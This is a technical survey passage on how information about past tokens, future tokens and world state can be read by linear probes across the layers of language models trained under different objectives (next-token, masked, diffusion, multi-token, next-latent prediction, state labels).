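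Information about the current input token does not always fade steadily across layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted linear probes for the token's identity at every layer of recent language models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the output. Probing only a few layers could miss that recovery.

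### Separate vectors for storage and prediction

In an ordinary transformer, it is hard to tell whether information fades because no later position needs it or because the next-token prediction displaces it. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) compares ordinary transformers with models that use one vector per token for storage and another for prediction. Kim calls the storage vector "state", but it holds context from the text and need not contain the state of a world. The designs differ as follows.

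| Design | Vectors per token | Weights | What each prediction layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (single-stream) | One | One set | The same hidden states that store context |
| State–Prediction Separation (SPS), an earlier design | Two | Shared by both vectors | The storage vectors entering the same layer |
| Two-tower | Two | Separate | The output of the storage layer with the same number |
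| Sequential | Two | Separate | The output of the last storage layer |

In the two designs with separate weights, the prediction tower reads from the storage tower but never writes to it. Only the top of the prediction tower produces next-token probabilities, so the storage tower's training signal comes entirely through the prediction tower. Kim trained the models on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The main ordinary transformer had 12 layers. The towers had either 6 layers each, which matched the transformer's computation and non-embedding parameter count, or 12 each, which doubled that parameter count.

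Linear probes at every layer then predicted either the previous token or the next one. The table gives the top-layer losses (lower is better) for predicting the previous token from the storage vector and the next token from the prediction vector.

| Model | Previous token, nats | Next token, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 12 layers | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| SPS, 12 layers | 2.70 | 3.61 |
| Two-tower, 6 + 6 | 2.09 | 3.64 |
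| Sequential, 6 + 6 | 1.95 | 3.63 |
| Two-tower, 12 + 12 | 2.93 | 3.52 |
| Sequential, 12 + 12 | 2.03 | 3.51 |
| Guess from the current token alone | 5.24 | 5.24 |

In the ordinary transformer, the probe could recover the previous token through most of the layers, but much of this information disappeared abruptly after layer 10. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, which means the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the true previous token fell from about 12 percent to 2 percent.

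The same thing happened more gradually in the prediction vectors of the other designs. Their previous-token loss rose from 3.44 nats at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12 in the 12 + 12 Sequential model, and from 2.70 at layer 5 to 4.35 at layer 12 in the matching Two-tower model. Meanwhile, the next token became easier to read from these vectors. It stayed hard to read from the storage vectors, whose next-token loss at the top was between 4.8 and 5.4 nats, about the same as a guess from the current token.

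SPS helps to explain the late drop in the ordinary model. No later layer uses the top storage vector in SPS, and no later position uses the last hidden state of an ordinary transformer. Yet the previous token stayed much more readable in the SPS vector, with a loss of 2.70 nats compared with 3.98 in the ordinary model. So the information probably doesn't disappear just because later computation doesn't use it. The need to produce next-token probabilities from the same vector seems to matter more.

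Storing the previous token helps a model continue repeated phrases. If a name has appeared before, the model can find the earlier position that followed the first half of the name and copy the token there. It can find that position only if the position holds a record of the token before it. In the models with separate towers, attention heads in the storage tower made most of these records, and heads in the prediction tower searched for them. Disabling the three storage heads that attended most to the previous token raised the loss on copyable tokens by 0.095 to 0.202 nats, compared with at most 0.020 for heads that attended little to it.

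Sequential was also the better language model. With 6 layers in each tower, its loss on held-out text was 2.801 nats per token, compared with 2.865 for the ordinary transformer that used the same compute. Within the prediction tower, the probe reached the same next-token losses three to four layers earlier in Sequential than in the Two-tower model. But Sequential's prediction tower comes after its entire storage tower, so counting from the input, the next token becomes readable several layers later than in the Two-tower model.

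All of Kim's models minimise the same next-token loss, so these differences come from the architecture. Two models with the same objective can differ by nearly 2 nats in how readable the previous token is at the top, so a difference between next-token and multi-token models might come from the added heads rather than the objective.

The probes' targets were tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how well probes would recover a board position or a location. A walker's current location might fade less than the previous token because it still restricts what comes next. The absolute losses also underestimate how much information is present. The next-token probe on the ordinary transformer had a loss of 3.69 nats, while the model's own output matrix, which is also linear, reached about 2.87 on a similar but not identical test.

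### A goal that becomes readable midway

Models of agents' behaviour offer a closer match to world state. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a six-layer transformer on records of agents moving around a 7 × 7 grid with walls and eight coloured cells. Each agent had to visit certain colours in a certain order. The model's input showed the map and the agent's position at every step, but not the agent's goal. The model learned mainly to predict the next action, with little or no weight on predicting the next observation.

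The hidden variable was the agent's current subgoal, one of four pairs of colours to visit in turn. It is part of the current state of the process that generates the moves, and it also carries information about moves many steps ahead. Linear probes identified it with about 30 percent accuracy in the lower layers and about 50 percent from roughly the middle of the network. The four subgoals occur equally often in the training tasks, so guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time, and the probes therefore recovered very little from the lower layers.

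An agent's first steps may fit several subgoals, so 50 percent accuracy is a better result than it seems. As in the maze experiment, the probes assigned more probability to the true answer as the agent's moves provided more evidence.

In models trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy dropped again near layer 6, the last layer. The two uses of a hidden state would explain this drop. If two subgoals both lie to the north, the output needs only "north", and a well-trained final layer can discard the difference between them. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also report, from a different plot, that decoding stayed strong from layer 4 to the final layer, so the late drop was probably small compared with the earlier rise.

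This curve peaks in the middle layers for a variable that the model must infer, under an objective close to pure next-token prediction. Its shape also depends on the amount of training, so a briefly trained model and a fully trained one could differ at the last layer for reasons unrelated to their objectives.

### Masked and diffusion language models

Other objectives require the last layer to hold different information. Masked language modeling hides or replaces some tokens in a sentence and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. The last hidden state at a position must therefore yield the token at that position rather than the next one.

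In the masked language model that Voita and colleagues studied, information about the input token decreased through the lower layers, as in their left-to-right model, but recovered in the top two. Information about neighbouring tokens increased until the second layer and then declined. They describe this as two stages, in which the model first gathers context and then reconstructs the token. They also studied the encoder of a translation model, which passes its hidden states to a decoder instead of predicting tokens itself. Its top layer retained most of the information about the input token's identity.

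The models differed in attention as well as objective. The masked model could attend in both directions, while the left-to-right model could attend only to earlier tokens. This also complicates any probe for an upcoming state. If a masked model receives a whole walk at once, its hidden state at step 10 can contain the location at step 12, copied from the later tokens. That location is upcoming in the sense used here only if the researcher hides everything after step 10.

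Diffusion language models extend the masked objective to whole texts. They learn to restore text with anywhere from a few to nearly all of its tokens hidden, and they generate text by filling in a blank sequence over several passes. The newer layer-wise studies found for these models measure related properties, but none probes for world state. It is therefore unknown whether a probe could read a location or board state at an earlier or later layer than in a left-to-right model.

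*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli et al., 2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, layers 1 to 13 changed it very little, and most of the change came later. Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, had no similar run of layers. LLaDA kept 94 percent of its score on school mathematics problems with six layers skipped, whereas Qwen2.5 kept only 42 percent with four skipped.

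A third model, Dream, was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights and then trained with a diffusion objective, but its pattern still closely resembled Qwen2.5's. Comparing probe curves for Dream and Qwen2.5 might therefore understate the effect of the diffusion objective. Comparing LLaDA with Qwen2.5 would not isolate that effect either, because they differ in more than their objective. LLaDA's plateau also would not determine where a probe succeeds, since even a small change to a hidden state can make a variable linearly readable.

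*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), suggests that the answer could depend on the task. They estimated how much each connection in a network contributed to the correct answer, then calculated the average layer, weighted by contribution. On Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, the average layer moved from 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to 4.8 in Dream, and from 17.1 to 5.3 in a second pair of models. On a task that needs only the preceding text, identifying which person in a short story received something, it moved slightly later, from 17.5 to 20.4 in the first pair and from 18.2 to 19.8 in the second.

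These numbers measure where the most influential computation happens, which may not be where a probe first succeeds. Kong and colleagues also point out that the conversion changes the objective, the training data and the way the model generates text. Any of these changes could have moved the computation.

Two studies fitted linear probes to diffusion models, but for other properties. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) decoded sentiment and topic from four of them. In Dream, the sentiment probe was already 88.5 percent accurate at layer 0 and reached 97.6 percent by layer 13 of 28. Topic accuracy peaked later, at layer 23. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) used probes to predict whether a program would be correct. The best layer was near the top in a left-to-right coding model and earlier in a diffusion model, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

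The closest work on world state is *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025). Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models to predict the next Othello move, and all seven learned features of the board. The models included T5 and BART, which were originally trained to restore damaged text, but every model was trained on Othello in the same way, so the results compare architectures under one objective.

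## Training to predict several tokens or the next hidden state

Several newer objectives train a model to predict further ahead than the next token. This could encourage the model to keep the grid walker's position in every hidden state, because the position helps predict many later wall reports as well as the next one. The objectives differ in what they predict, where the extra loss enters the network, and whether the prediction can use the true tokens in between.

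### The losses and where they act

Multi-token prediction (MTP) trains the model to predict the next $k$ tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTP}}=-\frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i(X_{t+i}\mid X_{1:t})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over positions in the training text and each $p_i$ comes from a separate output head. In the most common design, each head is a single transformer layer on top of a shared trunk. In the notation of *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), the trunk ends at layer $L-1$, and the next-token head serves as the last layer. All $k$ predictions therefore train layers 1 to $L-1$, but each head learns from only one of them. The heads contain attention, so they can also collect information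 from earlier positions, and no single trunk vector has to hold everything that the predictions need.

Each MTP head predicts its token without taking the earlier heads' tokens as input. Suppose a walker in one situation will go left twice or right twice, with equal probability, and in another will go left then right or right then left, also with equal probability. In both, each head of a two-token model should give left and right equal probability, so the loss at that step doesn't require the model to distinguish the two situations.

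Joint multi-token prediction (JTP) avoids this problem by supplying the true tokens in between. In the notation of Teoh and colleagues, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JTP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[-\log p(X_{t+1}\mid h_t)-\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log p\big(X_{t+i+1}\mid \mathrm{Fetch}(h_t,X_{t+1:t+i})\big)\Big]$$

where $h_t$ is the last hidden state, $d$ is the number of tokens predicted beyond the next one, $\lambda$ is a weight, and Fetch is a small module that combines $h_t$ with the tokens that followed. Both terms act on the last hidden state.

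The Belief State Transformer (BST) uses one transformer to read the beginning of a text forwards and another to read the end backwards. From their last hidden states, it predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the end:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BST}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(X_{t+1}\mid h_{1:t},h_{t+k:T})-\log p(X_{t+k-1}\mid h_{1:t},h_{t+k:T})\big]$$

The loss covers every pair of beginning and ending, so the forward vector has to be useful whatever the ending is. Computing the loss over so many pairs slows training. On web text, even with only a tenth of the possible pairs, the BST completed 0.89 training steps per second, compared with 3.09 for an ordinary model.

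Next-latent prediction (NextLat) predicts the model's own next hidden state. A three-layer feedforward network $f_\psi$ takes the current hidden state and the true next token and outputs the change:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=h_t+f_\psi(h_t,X_{t+1})$$

Applying the network repeatedly gives predictions for $d$ steps. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NextLat}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\lambda_h\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}],\hat h_{t+i}\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

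where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. Smooth L1 is a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones. The last term compares the token probabilities that the predicted and actual hidden states produce. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the actual later hidden state as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by making its hidden states more alike, and so easier to predict. All three terms act on the last hidden state and train the lower layers only through it.

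LightMTP, which Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LightMTP*, also predicts hidden states, but without seeing the tokens in between. A two-layer network $g$ reads the last hidden state and predicts hidden states from a middle layer $\ell$ at later positions. For a position $i$ steps ahead, the loss is

$$1-\cos\big(g_i(h_t^{L}),\,\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}^{\ell}]\big)$$

In the main experiments, $\ell$ is layer 16 of 24. One version predicts the hidden states at the next four positions, and the other predicts only the fourth.

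### Why predicting the next hidden state forces a belief state

Teoh and colleagues prove that a model which predicts both the next token and its own next hidden state perfectly must have a belief state in its last layer. For an ordinary transformer, which always gives the same output for the same input, the two conditions are

$$p(X_{t+1}\mid h_t)=P(X_{t+1}\mid X_{1:t})\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{t+1}=G(h_t,X_{t+1})$$

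where $G$ is a fixed function. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. At step $T-1$ only one token remains, and by the first condition $h_{T-1}$ predicts it as well as the full past does. Now suppose that $h_{t+1}$ is a belief state. The probability of everything after step $t$ splits into two factors:

$$P(X_{t+1:T}\mid h_t)=P(X_{t+1}\mid h_t)\,P(X_{t+2:T}\mid h_t,X_{t+1})$$

The first factor is correct by the first condition. For the second factor, $h_t$ and $X_{t+1}$ determine $h_{t+1}$, which predicts the remaining tokens as well as the full past does. So $h_t$ is also a belief state, and the same argument applies to each earlier position, back to the first token.

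Next-token prediction imposes only the first condition. Suppose two walkers are in corridors that look identical for the next three steps, after which one corridor ends and the other continues. A next-token model can give both walkers the same hidden state now and distinguish them later by attending to tokens from before the corridors. Under NextLat, the same hidden state and token would then have to lead to two different hidden states at some step. The small network gives only one output for each input, so it would be wrong for at least one walker. The model can remove this error only by giving the walkers different hidden states from the start.

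JTP has a weaker guarantee, and MTP has none. JTP guarantees a belief state only if the probabilities of the next $d+1$ tokens determine the whole future. For example, if a walker is in an open field where the next ten wall reports will be the same wherever it stands, JTP with $d=4$ does not guarantee a belief state.

The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe will find the walker's position, because it applies only to the last layer and does not specify how the information is encoded. If two squares lead to the same future tokens, a belief state can treat them as one. It can also contain far more than the position, because a complete copy of the history would satisfy the definition.

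Teoh and colleagues tested whether the small network had learned to update a state. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 tokens, each giving a reordering of five objects. The transformers had to output the resulting order after every step, so the task itself supervised the state. Neither the next-token transformer nor the NextLat one worked on longer sequences, but NextLat's small network was over 95 percent accurate on sequences of 36 tokens when it started from the transformer's first hidden state and ran without the transformer. That hidden state was therefore in a form that a simple rule could update one token at a time.

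They also trained 48-layer models on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, using a horizon of $d=8$ for all but the next-token model. Every model's top prediction was a legal turn 100 percent of the time on familiar kinds of routes, but the models differed on other measures.

| Model | Same continuation after two routes to the same place | Effective dimensions of hidden states | Valid routes despite random detours |
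|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| MTP | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| JTP | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

A model that represented only the current intersection and the destination would score 1.00 in the first column, because the route already taken would make no difference. NextLat came closest, but MTP was nearly as compact and performed equally well on detours, despite having no guarantee. JTP did worse than the next-token model on the first two measures. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how these objectives rank in practice. None of the measures tests whether a linear probe could identify the intersection.

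### Probing for tokens up to 20 steps ahead

Teoh and colleagues tested readout directly with the 20 probes on short stories. They trained eight-layer models on 2.7 million stories from the TinyStories dataset, with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens. They trained MTP, JTP and NextLat with horizons of both 1 and 8.

Probes on the BST, MTP and JTP models predicted the next token markedly worse than probes on the next-token model, while probes on NextLat matched them. The MTP and JTP results then got much worse for more distant tokens. Probes on NextLat predicted distant tokens best with either horizon, although with $d=1$ its loss only directly compared predictions one hidden state ahead. Each hidden state helps predict the one after it, so information about later tokens can pass back step by step.

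Further tests suggest that the hidden-state target matters more than the extra token predictions. The hidden-state term alone gave the best readout 20 tokens ahead with $d=1$, but the full loss was better with $d=8$. Replacing the last term of the full loss with a loss on the true tokens, as in MTP and JTP, made readout clearly worse with $d=1$ but made little difference with $d=8$. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, the hidden-state term alone raised accuracy from 33.1 to 50.7 percent, and the token-probability term alone raised it to 38.2 percent.

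NextLat may predict the next token as well as an ordinary model only on simple stories. On web text, with 1.3-billion-parameter models, Teoh and colleagues report a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 10.52 for next-token prediction, 10.83 for NextLat, 10.90 for MTP and 11.08 for JTP, all with $d=1$. NextLat's loss was 0.029 nats per token higher than the ordinary model's, and MTP's was 0.035 higher, so most of the advantage NextLat had over MTP on simple stories was gone.

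### What LightMTP costs the next token

Czinczoll and colleagues also probed for tokens 1 to 20 steps ahead, but in 24-layer models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on educational web text. For each distance, they took the last hidden state at up to two million positions, fitted the probes on 80 percent of them and tested on the rest. They split the data by position rather than by document, so some test examples probably had close neighbours in the training set. But they used the same positions for every model, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores.

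Their comparison included two forms of MTP, one with a transformer layer for each extra head and one with only a separate output matrix. They also tested DeepSeek's sequential design, in which each extra module receives the true token before the one it predicts, and Future Summaries, which predicts the hidden state of a second model trained to read from right to left.

In general, these methods and LightMTP made tokens two or more steps ahead easier to decode than next-token training did, but made the next token harder to decode. MTP with separate output matrices gave the best decoding of tokens two to five steps ahead. Its advantage then shrank, and from 12 steps onward it did worse than the next-token model. LightMTP improved decoding of nearby future tokens by less, but also worsened decoding of the next token by less.

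To compare these trade-offs, Czinczoll and colleagues define the anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost}=\frac{\text{increase in next-token loss, in bits per byte}}{\text{gain in accuracy on later tokens}}$$

Anticipation cost is the increase in bits per byte divided by the gain in later-token accuracy, both relative to next-token training. Suppose one objective adds 0.01 bits per byte and raises later-token accuracy by 2 percentage points. Its anticipation cost is 0.005 bits per byte per point. A second objective that adds 0.001 bits per byte and raises accuracy by 0.4 points has half the anticipation cost but only a fifth of the accuracy gain. A low anticipation cost can therefore mean that an objective changed very little, and the ratio becomes unstable when the gain is close to zero.

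The four lowest ratios of added loss to gain on later tokens came from versions of LightMTP, followed by MTP with separate output matrices. The ratios for Future Summaries and the DeepSeek design were about a hundred times that of the best LightMTP version, but apparently for different reasons. On held-out text, the DeepSeek design's loss was 0.066 bits per byte higher than that of next-token training, although this varied widely between runs. Future Summaries added only about 0.002, so its gain on later tokens was probably tiny. MTP added 0.013 with separate output matrices and 0.025 with transformer heads, while the main version of LightMTP matched the next-token model.

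Czinczoll and colleagues also tried a penalty to stop the target hidden states from becoming too similar. It made later tokens easier to decode from LightMTP but worsened the model's loss on ordinary text. They suggest that the two goals need the same limited space in the hidden state or require conflicting changes to the weights.

### A walker whose position is hidden

An informal experiment from August 2026 probed small transformers for position on a grid instead of for tokens. The models were trained on the moves and the local wall patterns but never saw the coordinates. A linear probe for the exact square scored about 0.71 on the next-token model and about 0.95 on NextLat and two versions of MTP.

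A strong nonlinear probe did not recover the position from the next-token model either, so nonlinear encoding is unlikely to explain the gap. The model may have kept the evidence about the position spread across several earlier hidden states, which next-token training allows, and combined it only when a prediction required it. Making the models four times larger widened the gap because the next-token model's score fell.

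The probe did no better on NextLat's hidden states than on MTP's, even though NextLat's were more compact. This may be because position affects so many later wall reports that predicting even a few tokens ahead requires knowing it. NextLat might do better on a task where position made no difference for a long time. This is a single small experiment, but it is the only one of these comparisons that probes for a world-state variable.

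### Why the results for MTP differ

The three experiments appear to disagree about MTP, but they measured different things.

| | Short stories | Web text | Hidden-position grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 layers | 24 layers, 1.4–1.5 billion parameters | Small transformers |
| Probe target | Tokens 1–20 steps ahead | Tokens 1–20 steps ahead | Current position |
| Score | Cross-entropy loss | Accuracy | Position readout |
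| MTP hidden state | End of the trunk, before the next-token head | Last hidden state, read directly by the output matrix | One hidden state |
| MTP compared with next-token training | Worse on the next token, then deteriorates with distance | Worse on the next token, better on nearby later ones | Better, about 0.95 against 0.71 |

The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, because the probes on the story models bypassed the transformer layer in MTP's next-token head. Czinczoll and colleagues removed that layer, so in all their models the probe and the output matrix take the same hidden state as input. The next token was still harder to decode under MTP, so the choice of layer may have exaggerated MTP's disadvantage on the stories but does not fully explain it.

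Czinczoll and colleagues gave their two MTP models 12 and 21 percent more text than the next-token model, and both still did worse on the next token, so undertraining is not the cause either. Model size may matter more. They cite an earlier finding that MTP harms models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters, and every model in the table is probably below that size. They also gave the extra loss the same weight in every method, whereas Teoh and colleagues tried six weights for MTP on the stories. Tuning that weight might reduce the harm to next-token prediction on web text.

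Despite their different conclusions, both studies found that MTP did worse, relative to next-token training, as the distance grew. In the web-text study, the MTP models were trained to predict the next four tokens, and their advantage was largest for tokens two to five steps ahead. The studies still disagree about how much MTP helps at those middle distances, and this is hard to settle because they used different scores. A probe can predict the right token more often but put more probability on the wrong token when it errs, which would raise its accuracy and worsen its cross-entropy.

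The grid result does not contradict either of them. A token 12 steps ahead depends on choices the writer or walker hasn't made yet, while the current position is already fixed. So an objective could make the position much easier to read while barely improving predictions of distant tokens. Scores near 0.95 also leave little room for differences between objectives.

Predicting hidden states looks better than predicting tokens in both token studies, but the studies tested different versions of hidden-state prediction. Czinczoll and colleagues did not include NextLat, so it is unclear whether having the true tokens in between makes a difference. MTP with separate output matrices still had the best readout for nearby tokens.

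### Probe curves for upcoming tokens

The two token studies probed one late layer per model, and the grid experiment reports one score per model, so none of them shows at what depth the extra information appears. In ordinary transformers, information about earlier tokens can be readable in the middle layers and fade near the output. An objective that looks ahead might only prevent that fading. In that case, a probe on a middle layer of the next-token grid model could recover the walker's position just as well, and the gap between 0.71 and 0.95 would exist only near the output.

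Full probe curves for upcoming state across these objectives do not seem to exist yet. The closest comparison is in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), which fitted readers to predict tokens one to three steps ahead from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B and of LayerSkip, a model whose early layers are also trained to predict the next token. The paper concludes that training early layers on the next token can make their hidden states more likely to carry information about several later tokens. Neither model was trained with multi-token prediction, and the readers predicted tokens rather than world state. But the result suggests that the depth at which a loss is applied could matter as much as how far ahead its target is.

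They mainly study looped models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times and are usually trained with a next-token loss after early passes as well as the last. With a small set of added weights, a single pass could propose several later tokens, which the full model then checked. This is weaker evidence about early readout than a linear probe gives, because the added weights changed the computation and the single pass could attend to final-pass hidden states at earlier positions.

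*Where's the Plan?* (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of three existing language models to predict the token $k$ steps ahead in general text. It counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew, and by $k=8$ it was indistinguishable at every layer from a baseline that used only token frequencies. If probes on a model trained with MTP or NextLat beat that baseline at $k=8$, the first layer where they did so would show where the objective had its effect.

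### How MTP can change what early layers learn

Theoretical work gives a reason to expect differences well below the last layer. Huang and colleagues studied a task in which several paths lead out from a start node and only one reaches the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the goal and the start, and must write out the path. One of their examples is

$$3\to7,\quad 6\to0,\quad 7\to2,\quad 3\to6,\qquad \text{goal }0,\ \text{start }3$$

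The first step is the hard one because both 7 and 6 follow 3. Starting from the goal, 0, is easier because only 6 leads to it.

Two layers of attention are enough to work backwards in this way. In the first layer, each token attends to the token just before it, so the start node at the end of the input picks up the goal, 0, and the 0 in the connection $6\to0$ picks up the 6. In the second layer, the start node attends to the 0 in the list that matches the goal and copies the 6 stored there.

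With next-token prediction alone, the first layer initially gets its training signal through an untrained second layer that averages over all positions. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the list but never directly before the last token, so the gradient reduces the first layer's attention to the previous position, which the solution needs to increase. Huang and colleagues prove this for inputs of ten tokens and attention weights that start at zero.

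MTP also trains the model to predict the token two positions ahead, which is the goal. In the simplified model, the extra head reads the first layer's output directly. The goal is always just before the last input token, so the first layer can reduce the loss on this extra prediction by attending one position back, whatever the second layer does. Once the first layer has learned this, the second layer only has to learn to match the goal with its entry in the list.

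Most MTP models have their heads at the top, so the proof does not apply to them directly, though the residual stream gives those heads a fairly direct route to the first layer's output. Huang and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths. With next-token training, it was 97 percent accurate on the training examples and 20 percent on new ones, no better than choosing a path at random. It attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. With MTP over three tokens, it solved every test example and attended heavily to the goal, mostly in layers 3 and 4.

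These averages of attention weights show where a model gathers information, but not what a probe could read afterwards. They suggest a testable prediction that, at the position where the model chooses its first step, probes for the goal, and then for the correct next node, should succeed in earlier layers of the MTP model.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for MTP's success, that it removes a shortcut. During next-token training, the model sees the correct path so far, and after the first step it only has to follow the one connection out of each node, so it can predict almost every token without planning. To rule this explanation out, they used trees that branch at every step. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data or larger models, but MTP still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited.

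Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, identify a possible drawback. They analyse a one-layer model that finds routes through a graph. If the current node is $i$ and the goal is $j$, its scores for the next node $k$ and the one after that, $k'$, are

$$s_1(k)=W^M_{i,k}+W^V_{j,k},\qquad s_2(k')=\sum_k\big(W^M_{i,k}+W^V_{j,k}\big)\,W^T_{k,k'}$$

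Next-token training makes $W^M$ encode which nodes are neighbours and $W^V$ encode which nodes lead to each goal. The two-step loss makes the transfer matrix $W^T$ encode which node can follow which, and it also changes the other two matrices.

Suppose a training route to a goal passes through square C. If the model underestimates the probability of C as the second step, the two-step loss strengthens the link between the goal and every square from which, according to $W^T$, the walker can reach C. One of these might be square B, which no training route to that goal used. The model thus learns that B leads to the goal, which it would not have learned from next-token training. But the same gradient strengthens the link between the walker's current square and B, even if there is a wall between them.

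In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, the benefit outweighed the harm from these false links. Training a model to predict two steps ahead can therefore improve its representation of distant goals while making its representation of the next move less accurate. The worse next-token predictions of the story and web-text models may have a similar cause, but no experiment has tested that yet.

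## Training on state labels, actions or reward

MTP and NextLat take their training targets from the token sequence or from the model's own hidden states. If researchers know the true state, they can also use it as a target. At the other extreme, they can train an agent with only a reward at the end of each episode. For the grid walker, the training signal might be the current square, the next step of a good route, or a single point for finishing in the right room.

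### State labels for the Rubik's Cube

Gupta and colleagues compared move prediction with two ways of adding state labels. Each training example is a scrambled cube followed by a shortest solution. The smaller cube, 2×2×2, has 24 coloured squares, and the training set has about 3.56 million scrambles. The baseline model learns only to predict the next move:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}}=-\log p(m_{t+1}\mid h_t^{L})$$

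The state loss covers the colour of every square after the moves so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}=-\frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24}\log p_i(s_{t,i}\mid h_t^{L}),\qquad p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(W_i h_t^{L})$$

Here $h_t^L$ is the last hidden state, $s_{t,i}$ is the true colour of square $i$, and $W_i$ is a matrix with one row for each of the six colours. In the pretraining version, the model first learns to predict the state on sequences of random moves, then trains on move prediction alone, without the matrices $W_i$. In the joint version, the model minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$ on the solutions. Joint training gives the cleaner comparison with the baseline because both use the same examples, while the pretrained model also trains on the random moves.

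Gupta and colleagues fitted 24 linear probes for each layer and time step after training the models. They trained each version with five random seeds and repeated the experiment on the 3×3×3 cube, which has 54 squares. On both cubes, the probes were more accurate on models trained with state labels, either in pretraining or jointly with moves, than on models trained only on moves.

The size of the effect is clearest in a follow-up experiment that varied the amount of state pretraining and kept the move training short. For the 2×2×2 cube, mean probe accuracy over the last four layers was 39 percent without state pretraining, and five passes over an eighth of the pretraining data raised it to 75 percent. For the 3×3×3 cube, accuracy rose from 56 percent and levelled off in a similar way.

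The 39 percent is probably not far above what a probe could score by always guessing each square's most common colour. One corner of the 2×2×2 cube never moves, so three of the 24 squares never change colour, and this guess would score $7/24$, or 29 percent, on a fully scrambled cube. It would score higher late in a solution, when most cubes are nearly solved, and a probe fitted to a single time step can take advantage of this. The model without pretraining also solved only 0.01 percent of the test cubes after its short move training, so its low probe score is weak evidence of how a competent move predictor represents the cube.

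### How a loss at the top reaches lower layers

The state loss applies only to the last hidden state, but it can make colours easier to read from earlier layers too. If $u_t^j$ is what layer $j$ adds to the residual stream, then, ignoring normalization,

$$h_t^L=h_t^\ell+\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L}u_t^j$$

The colour scores for square $i$ are therefore $W_ih_t^\ell$ plus the contributions of the later layers. If layer $\ell$ writes the right colour along the rows of $W_i$, that information goes straight to the output. The gradient of square $i$'s loss with respect to $h_t^\ell$ includes the term

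$$W_i^\top(p_i-y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is a vector with a one for the true colour and zeros elsewhere. This term pushes every layer to write the colours in a linear format as soon as it can compute them. The loss does not require this, because a model that kept the colours in another format until the last layer could do equally well. High scores in the middle layers are a likely result of state training, but not a guaranteed one.

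The comparison partly measures what the researchers trained into the joint model, because each $W_i$ in these equations is a linear classifier on the last hidden state, trained with the same cross-entropy as a probe. Fitting a new probe to the top of the joint model therefore mostly confirms that its training worked. The same is true to some degree of lower layers, because the residual stream connects them directly to the top.

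The pretrained model is a better test because its later training on moves did not directly reward making the colours readable. The state was still easier to read from this model than from the baseline, so training on moves either used the representation or did not erase it. Gupta and colleagues' interventions support the first explanation, since editing the decoded state changed moves more reliably in models trained with state labels.

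State labels also helped the models solve cubes. The table gives the percentage of 3×3×3 test cubes solved within three moves of the shortest solution. The last column shows results with reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts at each cube and rewards those that solve it.

| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
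| State, then moves | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| State and moves jointly | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Doubling the moves-only model's data added 0.3 points, while adding state labels to the same half of the data added 11. Across 41 models with different amounts of state pretraining, probe accuracy correlated with the improvement from reinforcement learning at 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger one. Leaving out the models with the lowest probe accuracy raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. But models with more state pretraining also had more training in total, so the correlations don't show that readable colours caused the improvement.

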